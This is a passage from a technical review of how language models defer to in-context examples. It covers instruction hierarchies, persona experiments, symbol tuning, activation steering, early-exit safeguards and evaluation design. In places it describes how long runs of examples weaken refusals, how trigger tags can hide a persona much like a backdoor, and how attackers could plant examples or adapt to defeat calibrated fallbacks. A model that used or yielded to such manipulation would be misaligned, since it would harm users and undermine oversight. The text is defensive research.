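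The 100 alignment answers are 20 repetitions of five questions, so they measure responses to those five fairly precisely but are a weak guide to responses to other questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, which also covered daily life, science and ethics, and AI and society, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74. The persona had little effect on the answers to many of the questions about AI and society. On the misalignment questions within that set, the score fell from about 91 to 68, so the drop is real but smaller than the original five questions suggested.

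Long runs of examples have also weakened models' refusals of harmful requests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Both companies have published rules about whose instructions their models should follow. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, each instruction has a level of authority:

| Level | What belongs to it | What can override it |
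|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fundamental rules | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI's rules for particular products or groups of users | OpenAI only |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever built the application | Root and system rules |
| User | The user's requests, and some defaults | Higher levels; users can change the defaults explicitly |
| Guideline | Weaker defaults, such as not swearing | Instructions or context |
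| No authority | Quoted text, tool output, the assistant's earlier messages | The model ignores instructions here unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

Demonstrations have no level on this list, so their authority depends on where they appear in the prompt. Developers often write them as an invented conversation with several assistant answers. OpenAI allows this, and notes that "assistant" messages need not have come from the model. But assistant messages and quoted text have no authority. A user can delegate authority to the examples by writing "follow the pattern in these examples", though presumably no more than the user has.

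On that reading, examples can change what a label means. They can also change a guideline, because context alone can override one. OpenAI gives the example of a user who implicitly allows swearing by asking for a realistic pirate. Examples can't change a root rule or a default that needs an explicit override. OpenAI adds that lower-level content, including the assistant's own earlier messages, should not influence how the model interprets higher-level principles. That would cover a run of earlier answers in Hitler's voice. GPT-4.1 did not meet this standard in the experiment, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match the document.

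OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The main addition relevant to demonstrations is a subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adapting to context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. This treats context as evidence of the user's intentions, which is also the sensible way to treat demonstrations.

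Mowshowitz complains that many of the new illustrations have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. OpenAI created a difficult case in the same revision when it moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, which lets users waive it. Suppose a prompt contains forty examples of an agent deleting files without mentioning it. The examples suggest that the user doesn't mind, but user-level rules need an explicit override and a pattern of behaviour isn't one, so the agent should still report what it deletes.

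Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, such as the businesses that build on it and their users. The writer of an email that a user pastes into a conversation isn't a principal, so instructions in the email have no authority of their own. Users have the right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", which include what their labels mean.

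That definition doesn't mention demonstrations either. They fit most naturally under the advice that Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, and ask when there is real ambiguity. Claude also has a short list of hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Askell and Carlsmith want it to keep to these even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. By the same reasoning, a long list of examples shouldn't persuade Claude to break them.

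### Should the limits be fixed?

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, except where mistakes would be very serious, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. The last exception applies especially well to examples, because writing another hundred takes almost no effort. If a safety limit were only a very strong prior, the belief-dynamics formula implies that a long enough prompt would override it. A fixed limit has no crossover point, though writing such a rule down doesn't guarantee that a trained model will follow it.

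Fixed limits also make sense when a few users could do enormous harm. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to withhold real help with dangerous pathogens even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 people who ask are honest, and each would gain one unit of benefit from an answer. If the remaining person would do more than 9,999 units of damage, refusing everyone is better than answering everyone. Examples that make a user look like a vaccine researcher don't change this calculation if an attacker could copy them.

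The case against fixed limits is that plenty of legitimate work needs examples of bad conduct. A novelist may want a bigot's dialogue to sound right. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* points out that a security company may want phishing emails to train a classifier that protects its customers, although scammers could use the same emails. A rule against imitating people with false beliefs would also have prevented persona research such as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), for which Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Claude Opus 4.6 write 120 false statements that each of 15 characters would have believed, and had Claude Sonnet 4 answer questions in character.

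Strict rules may also have side effects. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person. They also consider it a fault when a model refuses to engage with fiction or clearly hypothetical scenarios, or judges a request harmful by its superficial features.

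These arguments work better against broad limits than against fixed ones. A rule against giving working instructions for a biological weapon would hardly restrict a novelist, but one against imitating wicked people would exclude much of literature. OpenAI similarly imposes root rules only where it believes they are necessary across its wide range of developers and users.

It also helps to apply the limit to what the model produces, not to what the examples contain. Someone building a filter may show the model fifty abusive messages and ask it to label the next one "abusive" or "acceptable". The prompt is unpleasant, but the labels are correct and the output is a single word. A model that refuses because of the abuse in the prompt makes the superficial judgement that Askell and Carlsmith warn about.

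Writing new phishing emails is a harder case, because a scammer could send the output unchanged. A complete ban would deprive security companies of a useful tool, and an open policy would help criminals, so judgement seems more suitable than a fixed rule. The model needs information that the examples can't supply, such as whether the developer has verified the customer.

### Whether the imitation stays inside the task

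A model can label or imitate bad examples for one task without adopting them in other conversations, because their effect disappears with the prompt unless the application saves the conversation as a memory or uses it for training. It is less certain that the model can keep them from affecting its answers to later questions in the same conversation. Llama's answers about ruling the world show that a persona can spread to those questions.

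Berczi and colleagues also found that models can limit a persona to certain prompts. They put tags around the Hitler facts and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers typical of an AI, such as saying it has no birthplace. When the test question was also tagged, the model identified as Hitler almost every time. Without tags, it stayed closer to its normal behaviour. When the researchers tagged the ordinary answers instead, the pattern reversed, so the tags controlled the persona.

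This supports the reply, at least when the prompt clearly marks the role and also shows the model's normal behavior. But the tags worked even though nothing indicated that the role had a legitimate purpose. Anyone who can write the context could use the same method to hide a persona behind a trigger, much like the backdoors in poisoned examples.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true. They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 biographical facts about characters such as Charles Darwin and measured the effect with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. One test statement was that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", a theory of Darwin's time that physicists have since abandoned. The facts changed what the model said but had little effect on the probes' scores.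 False statements the character would have believed scored slightly higher than other falsehoods on the same topics, but still well below the level that would count as true.

Even fine-tuning on 300 answers in character had a fairly shallow effect. When the researchers had the fine-tuned Llama state one of the character's false beliefs and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it maintained the claim only 14% of the time. They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad material, such as poor medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. A Llama model trained that way maintained false claims 56% of the time. The two models were tested on different claims, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

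This evidence suggests that examples in a prompt lead a model to play a role more than they change its beliefs about the world. But the probes may measure how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model accepts it, and a test about aether can't show what happens to a model's values. Even if the model is only playing a role, the dangerous instructions it writes are no safer for the user who receives them.

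Fine-tuning is less predictable. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites experiments in which behaviour learned in one context spread broadly to others, and some in which describing the unwanted trait in the training prompts reduced the spread. If in-context examples work similarly, a user who states "these are a villain's lines for a play" may limit the spread of the villain's behaviour better than one who supplies only the lines, but this would need to be tested separately.

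Counterexamples can bring a model out of a persona, but not always. After Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts for two passes through the data, putting ordinary AI answers in the prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it recovered only 14%. They also trained a version that took on the persona only when the question had tags, and it did so in 60% of its answers to tagged questions. Tagged counterexamples reduced that rate to zero, but with untagged ones the rate was 72%.

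Berczi and colleagues conclude that the untagged counterexamples strengthened the persona. But each figure is based on only about 100 answers, so the rise from 60% to 72% could be chance, and it is safer to conclude only that the counterexamples didn't help. A reminder to behave normally may therefore need the same format as the role it is supposed to end.

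## Training and run-time methods for applying the rule

A developer can train a model to follow a deference policy, or intervene while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. Most of the available methods push a model towards its examples or away from them, so the developer still has to know which direction is right for a given conflict.

### Training on labels without meaning

Instruction tuning does little to train a model to use the examples in a prompt, because the instruction and the ordinary label words already reveal the task. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* removes both clues. Researchers at Google took prompts from 22 classification datasets, deleted the instructions, and gave each prompt its own arbitrary labels, drawn from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters.

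Symbol tuning improved Flan-PaLM's ability to follow flipped labels, which had been worse than the untuned PaLM's. The training contained no flipped labels, yet accuracy against the flipped answer key, averaged over six datasets, rose by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one. The gains are large partly because the models started far below chance. Average accuracy afterwards was still only about 50%, with clear success on a few datasets, such as one that involves telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Symbol tuning therefore made the models rely less on the labels' ordinary meanings, but it didn't reliably get them to use the reversed ones.

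It also changed performance on tasks without any conflict. These are average accuracies over eleven new tasks, with an instruction in the prompt:

| Flan-PaLM model | Ordinary labels, before | Ordinary labels, after | Arbitrary labels, before | Arbitrary labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 58.2% |
| 62B | 74.3% | 75.5% | 57.0% | 71.4% |
| 540B | 82.2% | 84.4% | 70.7% | 80.0% |

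The smallest model lost 6.3 points on ordinary labels, perhaps because it overfitted to the arbitrary ones. To prevent this, the researchers tried mixing in ordinary instruction-tuning data. A mixture with only 16% symbol-tuning data produced most of the improvement on arbitrary labels, but the ability to follow flipped labels kept improving as that percentage rose. A developer can therefore roughly control how far a model defers to its examples by adjusting the mixture.

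But the examples in symbol tuning are always right, which amounts to training at a context reliability of 1. This doesn't teach a model when to doubt them. To teach that, a developer would also need prompts in which the examples are wrong and some clue, such as their source, indicates that they are.

### Training on the task itself

If a convention will last for months, a team can train it into the model. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* fine-tunes a model on a single task, but puts several labelled examples in front of each training item and supplies examples again when the model is in use. With 30 labelled examples available for each task, Gemma-2 models had these average accuracies on 23 difficult reasoning tasks:

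| Method | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% |
| Examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Both | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |

On the step-following puzzle with "Yes" and "No" swapped, the researchers also added a warning to the prompt that all the answers were flipped. The warning significantly improved the performance of both kinds of fine-tuned model, so a convention is worth stating even to a model that has trained on it.

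But training also preserves mistakes. If someone swapped two columns in the training data, correcting the prompt no longer fixes the problem. One precaution is to use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the team can remove the added weights if the convention turns out to be wrong. When combined with examples, LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning (67.6% against 68.8% for the 9-billion-parameter model).

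Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to learn other conventions from a prompt. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) show this mathematically in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, using a simplified attention model that predicts a weighted sum of its inputs. They fine-tune it to do one task without examples, then test it on that task and on a version with the sign of every weight in the sum reversed. If fine-tuning changes all the attention weights, the model can no longer learn either task from examples. Even with unlimited examples, its predictions are no better than always answering zero.

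Most of the damage disappears if fine-tuning changes only the value weights, which determine what information attention passes on, and leaves alone those that determine where it looks. Let *d* be the number of input features, and measure the avoidable error as a share of the error from always answering zero. With unlimited examples, it is then

1/(*d* + 4)²

on both the trained task and its reverse. Adding training prompts that contain examples lowers it to zero on the trained task but raises it to 4/(*d* + 4)² on the reverse. With 16 features, the error on the reversed task goes from 0.25% to 1%. That is small, and real models are far more complicated, but it suggests that a team whose customers use opposite conventions should keep separate sets of added weights for them.

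How a model uses in-context examples also depends on which ones appeared in its training prompts. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on translation, database queries and other tasks. Models trained with randomly chosen examples learned to disregard them, and gained little even when the prompt contained a near-duplicate of the new item. Models always trained with similar examples became somewhat more prone to blind copying, and often did worse when no close match was available. Models avoided both problems when some training prompts had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones.

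Malu and colleagues tested for blind copying by shuffling the answers in the prompt. They counted a model as using the context correctly if it took the answer attached to the most similar example, even though the shuffle had made that answer wrong. This is a sensible test of whether a model matches inputs to answers, but someone who can plant a near-duplicate of the question with a false answer could easily mislead a model with this skill.

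### Training a switch between context and memory

A model can also learn to follow or ignore its context on request. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained models on pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction. For example, both prompts might state that the capital of France is London and then ask for the capital of France. The right answer is Paris if the instruction is "Ignore the context" and London if it is "Only listen to the context".

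The models were scored by pair accuracy, which counts a pair only if the model answers both prompts correctly. A model that always follows the context gets half the prompts right but has a pair accuracy of zero. After fine-tuning, instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 85% to 95%. Llama reached about 88% without fine-tuning when the prompt contained ten worked examples of the task.

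Accuracy was lower when the model had to reason from the context instead of copying an answer from it. One such test redefined a number, as in "5 = 9", and then asked for (5 + 1)/2. Applying a user's convention to a new item is more like this reasoning than like copying "London", so the high scores probably overstate how well the method would work for redefined labels.

Minder and colleagues then looked for where the model represents the choice. They copied activations from one prompt of a pair into the other and checked whether the answer switched. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the outputs of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch it. Later layers, especially layer 24, seem to use the choice to retrieve the matching answer.

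At layer 16, they found a single direction in the activations that controls it. If *h* is the activation at the end of the prompt and *u* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the intervention is

*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u* + *cu*

The subtraction removes *h*'s component along *u*, and the last term adds a chosen amount in that direction. The rest of the activation stays the same. With *c* = 6 the model tends to answer from the context, and with *c* = −6 from memory.

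When this setting replaced the written instruction, the fine-tuned Llama had a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with the instruction. The same direction gave the original instruction-tuned Llama a pair accuracy of 73%, far higher than with written instructions. This suggests that fine-tuning used a mechanism the model already had. In the base model, the intervention scored 0% on its own but worked very well when the prompt contained ten examples.

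### Steering without fine-tuning

Later researchers found such a direction more cheaply. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, gave a model many questions, once alone and once after a false statement, and averaged the activations for each version. The difference between the two averages is the steering direction. Adding it pushes the model towards memory, and subtracting it pushes towards the context. They applied it at the layer where the two averages point in the most different directions. On NQ-Swap, whose passages contain substituted answers, they compared it with the direction from Minder and colleagues' method:

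| Model | Answers from memory: no steering | Minder | Lou | Answers from context: no steering | Minder | Lou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 50.8% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 46.1% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 58.6% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 60.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 52.1% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 54.6% | 60.2% |

The newer direction did better in every case, but neither comes close to full control. Even when steered towards memory, Llama gave the remembered answer to only 57% of the questions.

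A direction learned from these simple conflicts also affected more realistic tasks. On a retrieval test whose documents deliberately contain false facts, steering towards the context raised Llama's score from 62% to 82%. The model scores points on this test by repeating the false facts, so the same setting would be harmful when documents are unreliable. On tests of following written rules, the gains were only 0.4 to 4.3 points.

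Steering can lower accuracy when there is no conflict. Lou and colleagues tested this on questions that the model answered correctly, with the conflicting passage removed. Steering towards memory lowered accuracy from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset, and steering towards the context lowered it to between 86% and 92%. Accuracy could only fall from 100%, but a loss of up to 19 points is a good reason to steer only after detecting a conflict.

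The same idea works less well for pictures. In *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026), a learned direction raised average pair accuracy across six vision-language models from 14.7% to 37.7%, with no instruction in the prompt. A random direction didn't help, so the improvement came from the learned direction, but the models still failed on most pairs.

Separate proxy models can also provide gradual control, as in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025). Shifting the control towards what the model already knows lowered a context-following score by 15.9 points for a Llama model and 32.8 points for a Qwen model.

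Steering requires access to a model's activations, so customers of a closed model can't do it themselves and have to rely on written instructions. It also requires choosing whether to favor the context or what the model already knows. Minder and colleagues suggest that future models might learn to make this choice automatically. Until then, the choice could depend on an estimate of the context's reliability, such as the one that sets the prior in Pham and Tran's selector.

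### Where false examples take effect

Mistaken or planted examples affect a model's answer late in its processing, and a safeguard can exploit this. Halawi and colleagues showed this late effect by reading a provisional answer from each layer, applying to its activations the step that normally turns the last layer's output into words. After the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the prompt's labels were correct or swapped. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. From there on, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with swapped ones.

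Switching off all layers after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with swapped labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, while its accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Switching off just the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well. The benefit varied between models, and for GPT-NeoX it was less than one percentage point.

Halawi and colleagues also identified five heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item and make the model more likely to repeat those labels. Removing these heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels. But the heads that Gao and Gao found, which let a model learn made-up labels, seem to have much the same function. Permanently removing such heads would therefore probably make it harder for users to define their own conventions.

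### Leaving early or ignoring the examples

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, decide separately for each prompt whether to use the examples. Their system reads a provisional answer after each layer in the second half of the network, along with the probability the model gives it. As soon as this probability reaches a threshold λ, the system stops and returns that answer. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system discards the examples and returns the full model's zero-shot answer. The system skips the first half of the network because early layers often give wrong answers a high probability.

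The threshold comes from calibration data, a collection of prompts with known answers and a mixture of good and bad examples. For each prompt, the system compares two losses:

loss = (error with the examples) − (error without them)

If an error counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the score with examples minus the score without them is 1 when the examples turn a right answer wrong, −1 when they turn a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, the highest acceptable average of this difference. With ε = 0.05, the examples may lower accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

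A statistical procedure called Learn then Test checks each candidate threshold. It accepts a threshold only if the calibration results would have been very unlikely had the true average loss been above ε. The procedure needs losses between 0 and 1, however, and these run from −1 to 1. Earlier work dealt with negative losses by counting them as zero. Wynn and colleagues rescale both the loss and the tolerance instead:

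rescaled value = (original value − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

Here *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible losses, −1 and 1, so a tolerance of 0.05 becomes (0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525. On the new scale, 0.5 means that the examples make no difference, so 0.525 is only slightly worse than neutral. It doesn't mean that the system tolerates errors on half the prompts.

Suppose that among 100 calibration prompts the examples spoil 8 right answers, correct 5 wrong ones and leave the other 87 unchanged:

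| Method | Average loss | Tolerance | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | (8 − 5)/100 = 0.03 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Rescaled | (8 × 1 + 87 × 0.5 + 5 × 0)/100 = 0.515 | 0.525 | Yes |
| Negative losses counted as zero | 8/100 = 0.08 | 0.05 | No |

Rescaling the losses never changes the decision, because the average of the rescaled losses equals the rescaled average. Counting improvements as zero makes the system more cautious, so it loses help from good examples.

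A hundred prompts would be too few to accept the threshold with confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can differ from the true average by chance, gives a rough estimate of how many are needed. For a single candidate threshold, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the team needs about 2,400 calibration prompts if the examples make no difference on average, but about 270 if they improve accuracy by 10 points. Wynn and colleagues use a somewhat tighter bound.

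### Results on nine tasks

Wynn and colleagues tested the system on eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and on the question-answering dataset SQuAD v2.0 with the older model T5-Large. For classification, half the prompts had correct examples and half had examples with swapped labels. The average loss stayed within the chosen tolerance for every model and task. This also held when the share of prompts with bad examples ranged from 5% to 90%, with the same share in the calibration data.

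With a tolerance of 0.05, the system ran on average 53% fewer layers on the classification tasks than the version that counted negative losses as zero. On SQuAD, it ran up to 81.8% fewer. These figures don't measure savings over an ordinary model. The Llama models have 32 layers and can't exit before layer 16, so they can skip at most half of them. A prompt that triggers the fallback takes more computation than usual, because the model must process the question again without the examples.

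SQuAD pairs some questions with a passage that contains the answer, and others with a misleading passage that contains only a plausible wrong one. The system fell back to its zero-shot answer on 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of the answerable ones. In the misleading cases, the zero-shot answer was better 71% of the time. The fallback therefore picks out bad passages better than chance, but it is used so rarely that it would improve only about 21 of every 1,000 answers to questions with misleading passages.

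In a separate check with the threshold at 0.5, the zero-shot answer was better on about 200 in 1,000 misleading questions. By that rough comparison, the fallback catches only about a tenth of the cases where it would help. One reason is that the system falls back only if the model is unsure about every token in the answer. Stricter rules were worse, because falling back when any token was uncertain made the system discard every passage, including the good ones. Wynn and colleagues warn that a long harmful answer might need only one or two confident tokens to prevent the fallback.

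### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is about average loss on new prompts that come from the same source as the calibration data, and it holds with a probability that the operator chooses in advance. It doesn't promise anything about a particular prompt, or even about all prompts with bad examples. Suppose good examples improve accuracy by 20 points, bad ones lower it by 25, and each kind makes up half of the prompts. The average loss is

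0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.025

This is within a tolerance of 0.05, even though everyone whose prompt contains bad examples gets much worse answers than the model would have given with no examples. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting negative losses as zero when protection matters more than performance. But that version also sometimes exceeded the tolerance on prompts with bad examples.

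The guarantee also fails if the mixture changes. If the share of prompts with bad examples rises from half to three quarters, the average loss in the same case becomes 0.1375, nearly three times the tolerance. The operator therefore still has to know the context reliability, because it is built into the calibration data. Once the threshold is fixed, an attacker who can query the system can also search for examples that make the model confidently wrong before the exit, and the calibration data will contain nothing like them.

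### When the zero-shot answer is the wrong baseline

The method assumes that the zero-shot answer is safe. If a user has deliberately redefined "negative" to mean a happy customer, the zero-shot answer to the film prompt is "positive", which is wrong. A model that reads 90% of reviews correctly is then right only 10% of the time without the examples. Staying within 5 points of that baseline guarantees an average accuracy of only 5%.

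Calibrating with the ordinary meanings of the labels is even worse. Each time the model correctly follows the user's convention, the system records that the examples turned a right answer into a wrong one, so the calibration will favour thresholds that suppress the convention.

Taking the model's answer from an early layer doesn't solve this either. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", the answers from early layers were no better than chance. Those layers can give the ordinary answer because the model learned it in training, but a convention that exists only in the examples doesn't affect the answer until later layers.

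A simple remedy is to state the convention in the instruction, which remains in the prompt when the system discards the examples. Wynn and colleagues' classification prompts replaced the usual labels with words such as "river" and "stone", and the instruction explained what each word meant. The zero-shot answers therefore used the intended convention, and the swapped examples contradicted it. The good results apply to prompts like these and may not hold when users define labels only by example.

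### Matching the method to the conflict

None of these methods should determine whether a model keeps to a safety limit. A team that trains or steers a model to follow its context more closely should also check that it still refuses what it refused before. For other conflicts, the choice depends mainly on who supplies the examples and whether the prompt states what they mean:

| Method | Conflict it suits | Where it is a poor choice |
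|---|---|---|
| Symbol tuning | Conventions that change from prompt to prompt, shown in trusted examples | Examples that outsiders can edit |
| Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt | One lasting convention, with a few dozen checked examples | Conventions that change often, or labels nobody has checked |
| Training on paired instructions | Factual conflicts in which the user can say which source to trust | Errors that the user doesn't know about |
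| Steering an internal direction | Conflicts with a document or picture, if the operator knows which source is better | Closed models, and prompts without a conflict |
| CAD and AdaCAD | Reliable documents that correct outdated knowledge | Documents that are often wrong |
| Prior-shift selector | Retrieved facts whose overall reliability the operator can estimate | Subjects the model knows little about |
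| Removing late attention heads | Systematic labelling mistakes in a task with ordinary labels | Redefined or arbitrary labels |
| Early exit with a zero-shot fallback | Mistaken examples in a stable task that the instruction fully defines | Conventions shown only in examples, and attackers who adapt |

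## Evaluating a deference policy

Once a team has built a deference policy into a model, it has to check that the model follows examples when it should and sets them aside when it shouldn't. A flipped-label test can't check both. Intended and corrupted sets can be the same text, as with the film prompt, and without a further cue the model has to treat them alike. If it always answers and follows a share F of the sets, its average score, counting right answers minus wrong ones, is

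(2F − 1)(2π − 1)

where π is again the share of sets that the user intended. Even a model with perfect judgement therefore can't do better than always following or never following, depending on π. The test measures a tendency to follow. Measuring judgement requires a cue in the prompt that separates the intended sets from the mistaken ones.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for agents that decide whether to use a tool, using two terms from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a model separates cases that call for action from cases that don't, and the criterion is how much evidence it needs before it acts. On one existing test, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (65% and 64%), but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, and Phi used it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't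 have. Dong and colleagues built a test from matched questions that need the same knowledge but have different answers because the situation differs, such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one.

### Step 1: Build matched prompts

A deference test can use the same design, with the examples held fixed and a cue that changes the right answer. For the film prompt, the pairs could look like this:

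| Cue | Following is right | Following is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "'Negative' means that the reviewer found no faults" | "'Negative' means that the reviewer disliked the film" |
| Source | The user typed the examples | An unknown contributor edited the examples last night |
| Pattern of errors | Reversed labels for every film | Reversed labels for one film, ordinary labels for the rest |

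In the last row, the new review in both versions should be about the film whose labels are reversed, and both prompts should contain the same number of reversed examples about that film.

A few people who haven't seen the answer key should then read the prompts and say which answer each one supports. If they can't tell the two versions apart, the cue is too weak and the pair measures only a tendency.

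Three control prompts help interpret the results. A prompt with the reversed examples and no cue shows whether the model requests clarification when the prompt doesn't indicate whether to follow them. A prompt with the cue and no examples shows whether the model is responding to the cue alone, in which case the test reveals little about how it uses examples. A prompt with ordinary, correct examples detects a policy that rejects all examples.

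### Step 2: Choose what to vary

| Factor | Possible levels | What a good policy should do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 1, 4, 16, 64 | Adopt a trusted convention early, and resist untrusted examples however many there are |
| Share of labels flipped | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | Follow a consistent pattern, not scattered errors |
| Order | Flipped examples first, last or mixed in | Give the same answer, unless the order is informative |
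| Source | User, shared store, unknown web page | Follow trusted sources more |
| Stakes | One review, ten thousand reviews | Ask more often when a mistake costs more |
| Strength of prior knowledge | Weak, medium, strong | Demand more evidence against a strong prior |

Testing every combination of factors would take 864 conditions, each in two versions. Varying one factor at a time from a base case takes only 14. It is also worth testing every combination of the number of examples and their source, because a model under a given policy might ignore four planted examples but follow 64. This brings the total to 20 conditions, or 4,000 prompts with 100 sets in each version of each condition.

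The errors should also vary in kind. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found that plausible wrong labels did the most damage. When 30% of the labels were wrong but easily confused with the correct ones, the examples no longer measurably helped.

The order of the passages can have a very large effect on the results. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a true passage and a false one about the same question, using only questions that each model could answer without the false passage. The models chose the false passage's answer 38.1% of the time when that passage came first and 3.9% when it came second, so a tester who used only one order would have reported either a serious weakness or almost none.

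The source needs more than one level for the same reason. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, told four models that a source had picked a particular wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and stated how often that source was right. These are the rates at which the models switched from a correct answer to the wrong option:

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
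|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded the most to the source's stated reliability, while Qwen did not respond to it at all. Testing only the 20% source would have made Gemma look like the most resistant model, and testing only the 90% source would have made it look like the most easily misled. It is harder to tell whether Gemma responded by the right amount, because every source in this comparison was wrong.

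In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to stakes, using a design that a team could copy. They gave five frontier models documents containing a claim that the models could recognise as false. The task was either low-stakes, such as updating personal notes, or high-stakes, such as drafting an official leaflet. They expected a careful model to comply less and mention the conflict more when the stakes were higher, when the document looked more authoritative, and when the subject was health rather than economics. None of the five models did so consistently.

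### Step 3: Record more than the answer

For each prompt, the tester should record whether the model gave the answer implied by the examples, the answer from its prior knowledge, or another answer. These counts give the rate at which the model follows the examples in each condition. The tester should also note whether the model asked a question, abstained, or pointed out the conflict.

An evaluation should count asking and abstaining separately. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) has a workable definition, in which the model should ask when the user can settle the matter by saying what they meant, and abstain when the question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer. For example, it should ask about reversed film labels and abstain on an obscure date.

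Without these counts, a policy can look better than it is. Wang and colleagues told models to use only passages that applied to the question. When passages were true but about the wrong year, place or person, this instruction roughly halved the rate of misled answers, mainly by making the models abstain. It also lowered accuracy even when the right passage was present.

An evaluation should also record the model's written reasoning where it is available, because a model that notices the conflict but doesn't mention it needs a different fix from one that doesn't notice it. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment by Luo and colleagues, Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their replies to the user.

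A model's zero-shot answer shows what it would have said without the added context. In Ravikiran and Vohra's main comparison, GPT-5.4 picked the suggested wrong option on 21.4% of all questions, but on only 10.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion. The higher figure includes questions it would have got wrong anyway. One correct answer can be a lucky guess, so repeating the zero-shot prompt several times gives a better measure of how strong the prior is.

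Finally, the tester needs the probability the model assigns to each answer to check calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The tester has to check intended and mistaken sets separately. A model that is always 80% sure, and is right on 95% of intended sets and 65% of mistaken ones, looks perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two, even though it is overconfident on the mistaken sets.

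### Step 4: Plot the score against π

Suppose a two-label test has 100 intended sets and 100 mistaken ones, and the models always answer. Model A follows 90% of both. Model B follows 60% of the intended sets and 10% of the mistaken ones. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives

A: π(0.9 − 0.1) + (1 − π)(0.1 − 0.9) = 1.6π − 0.8

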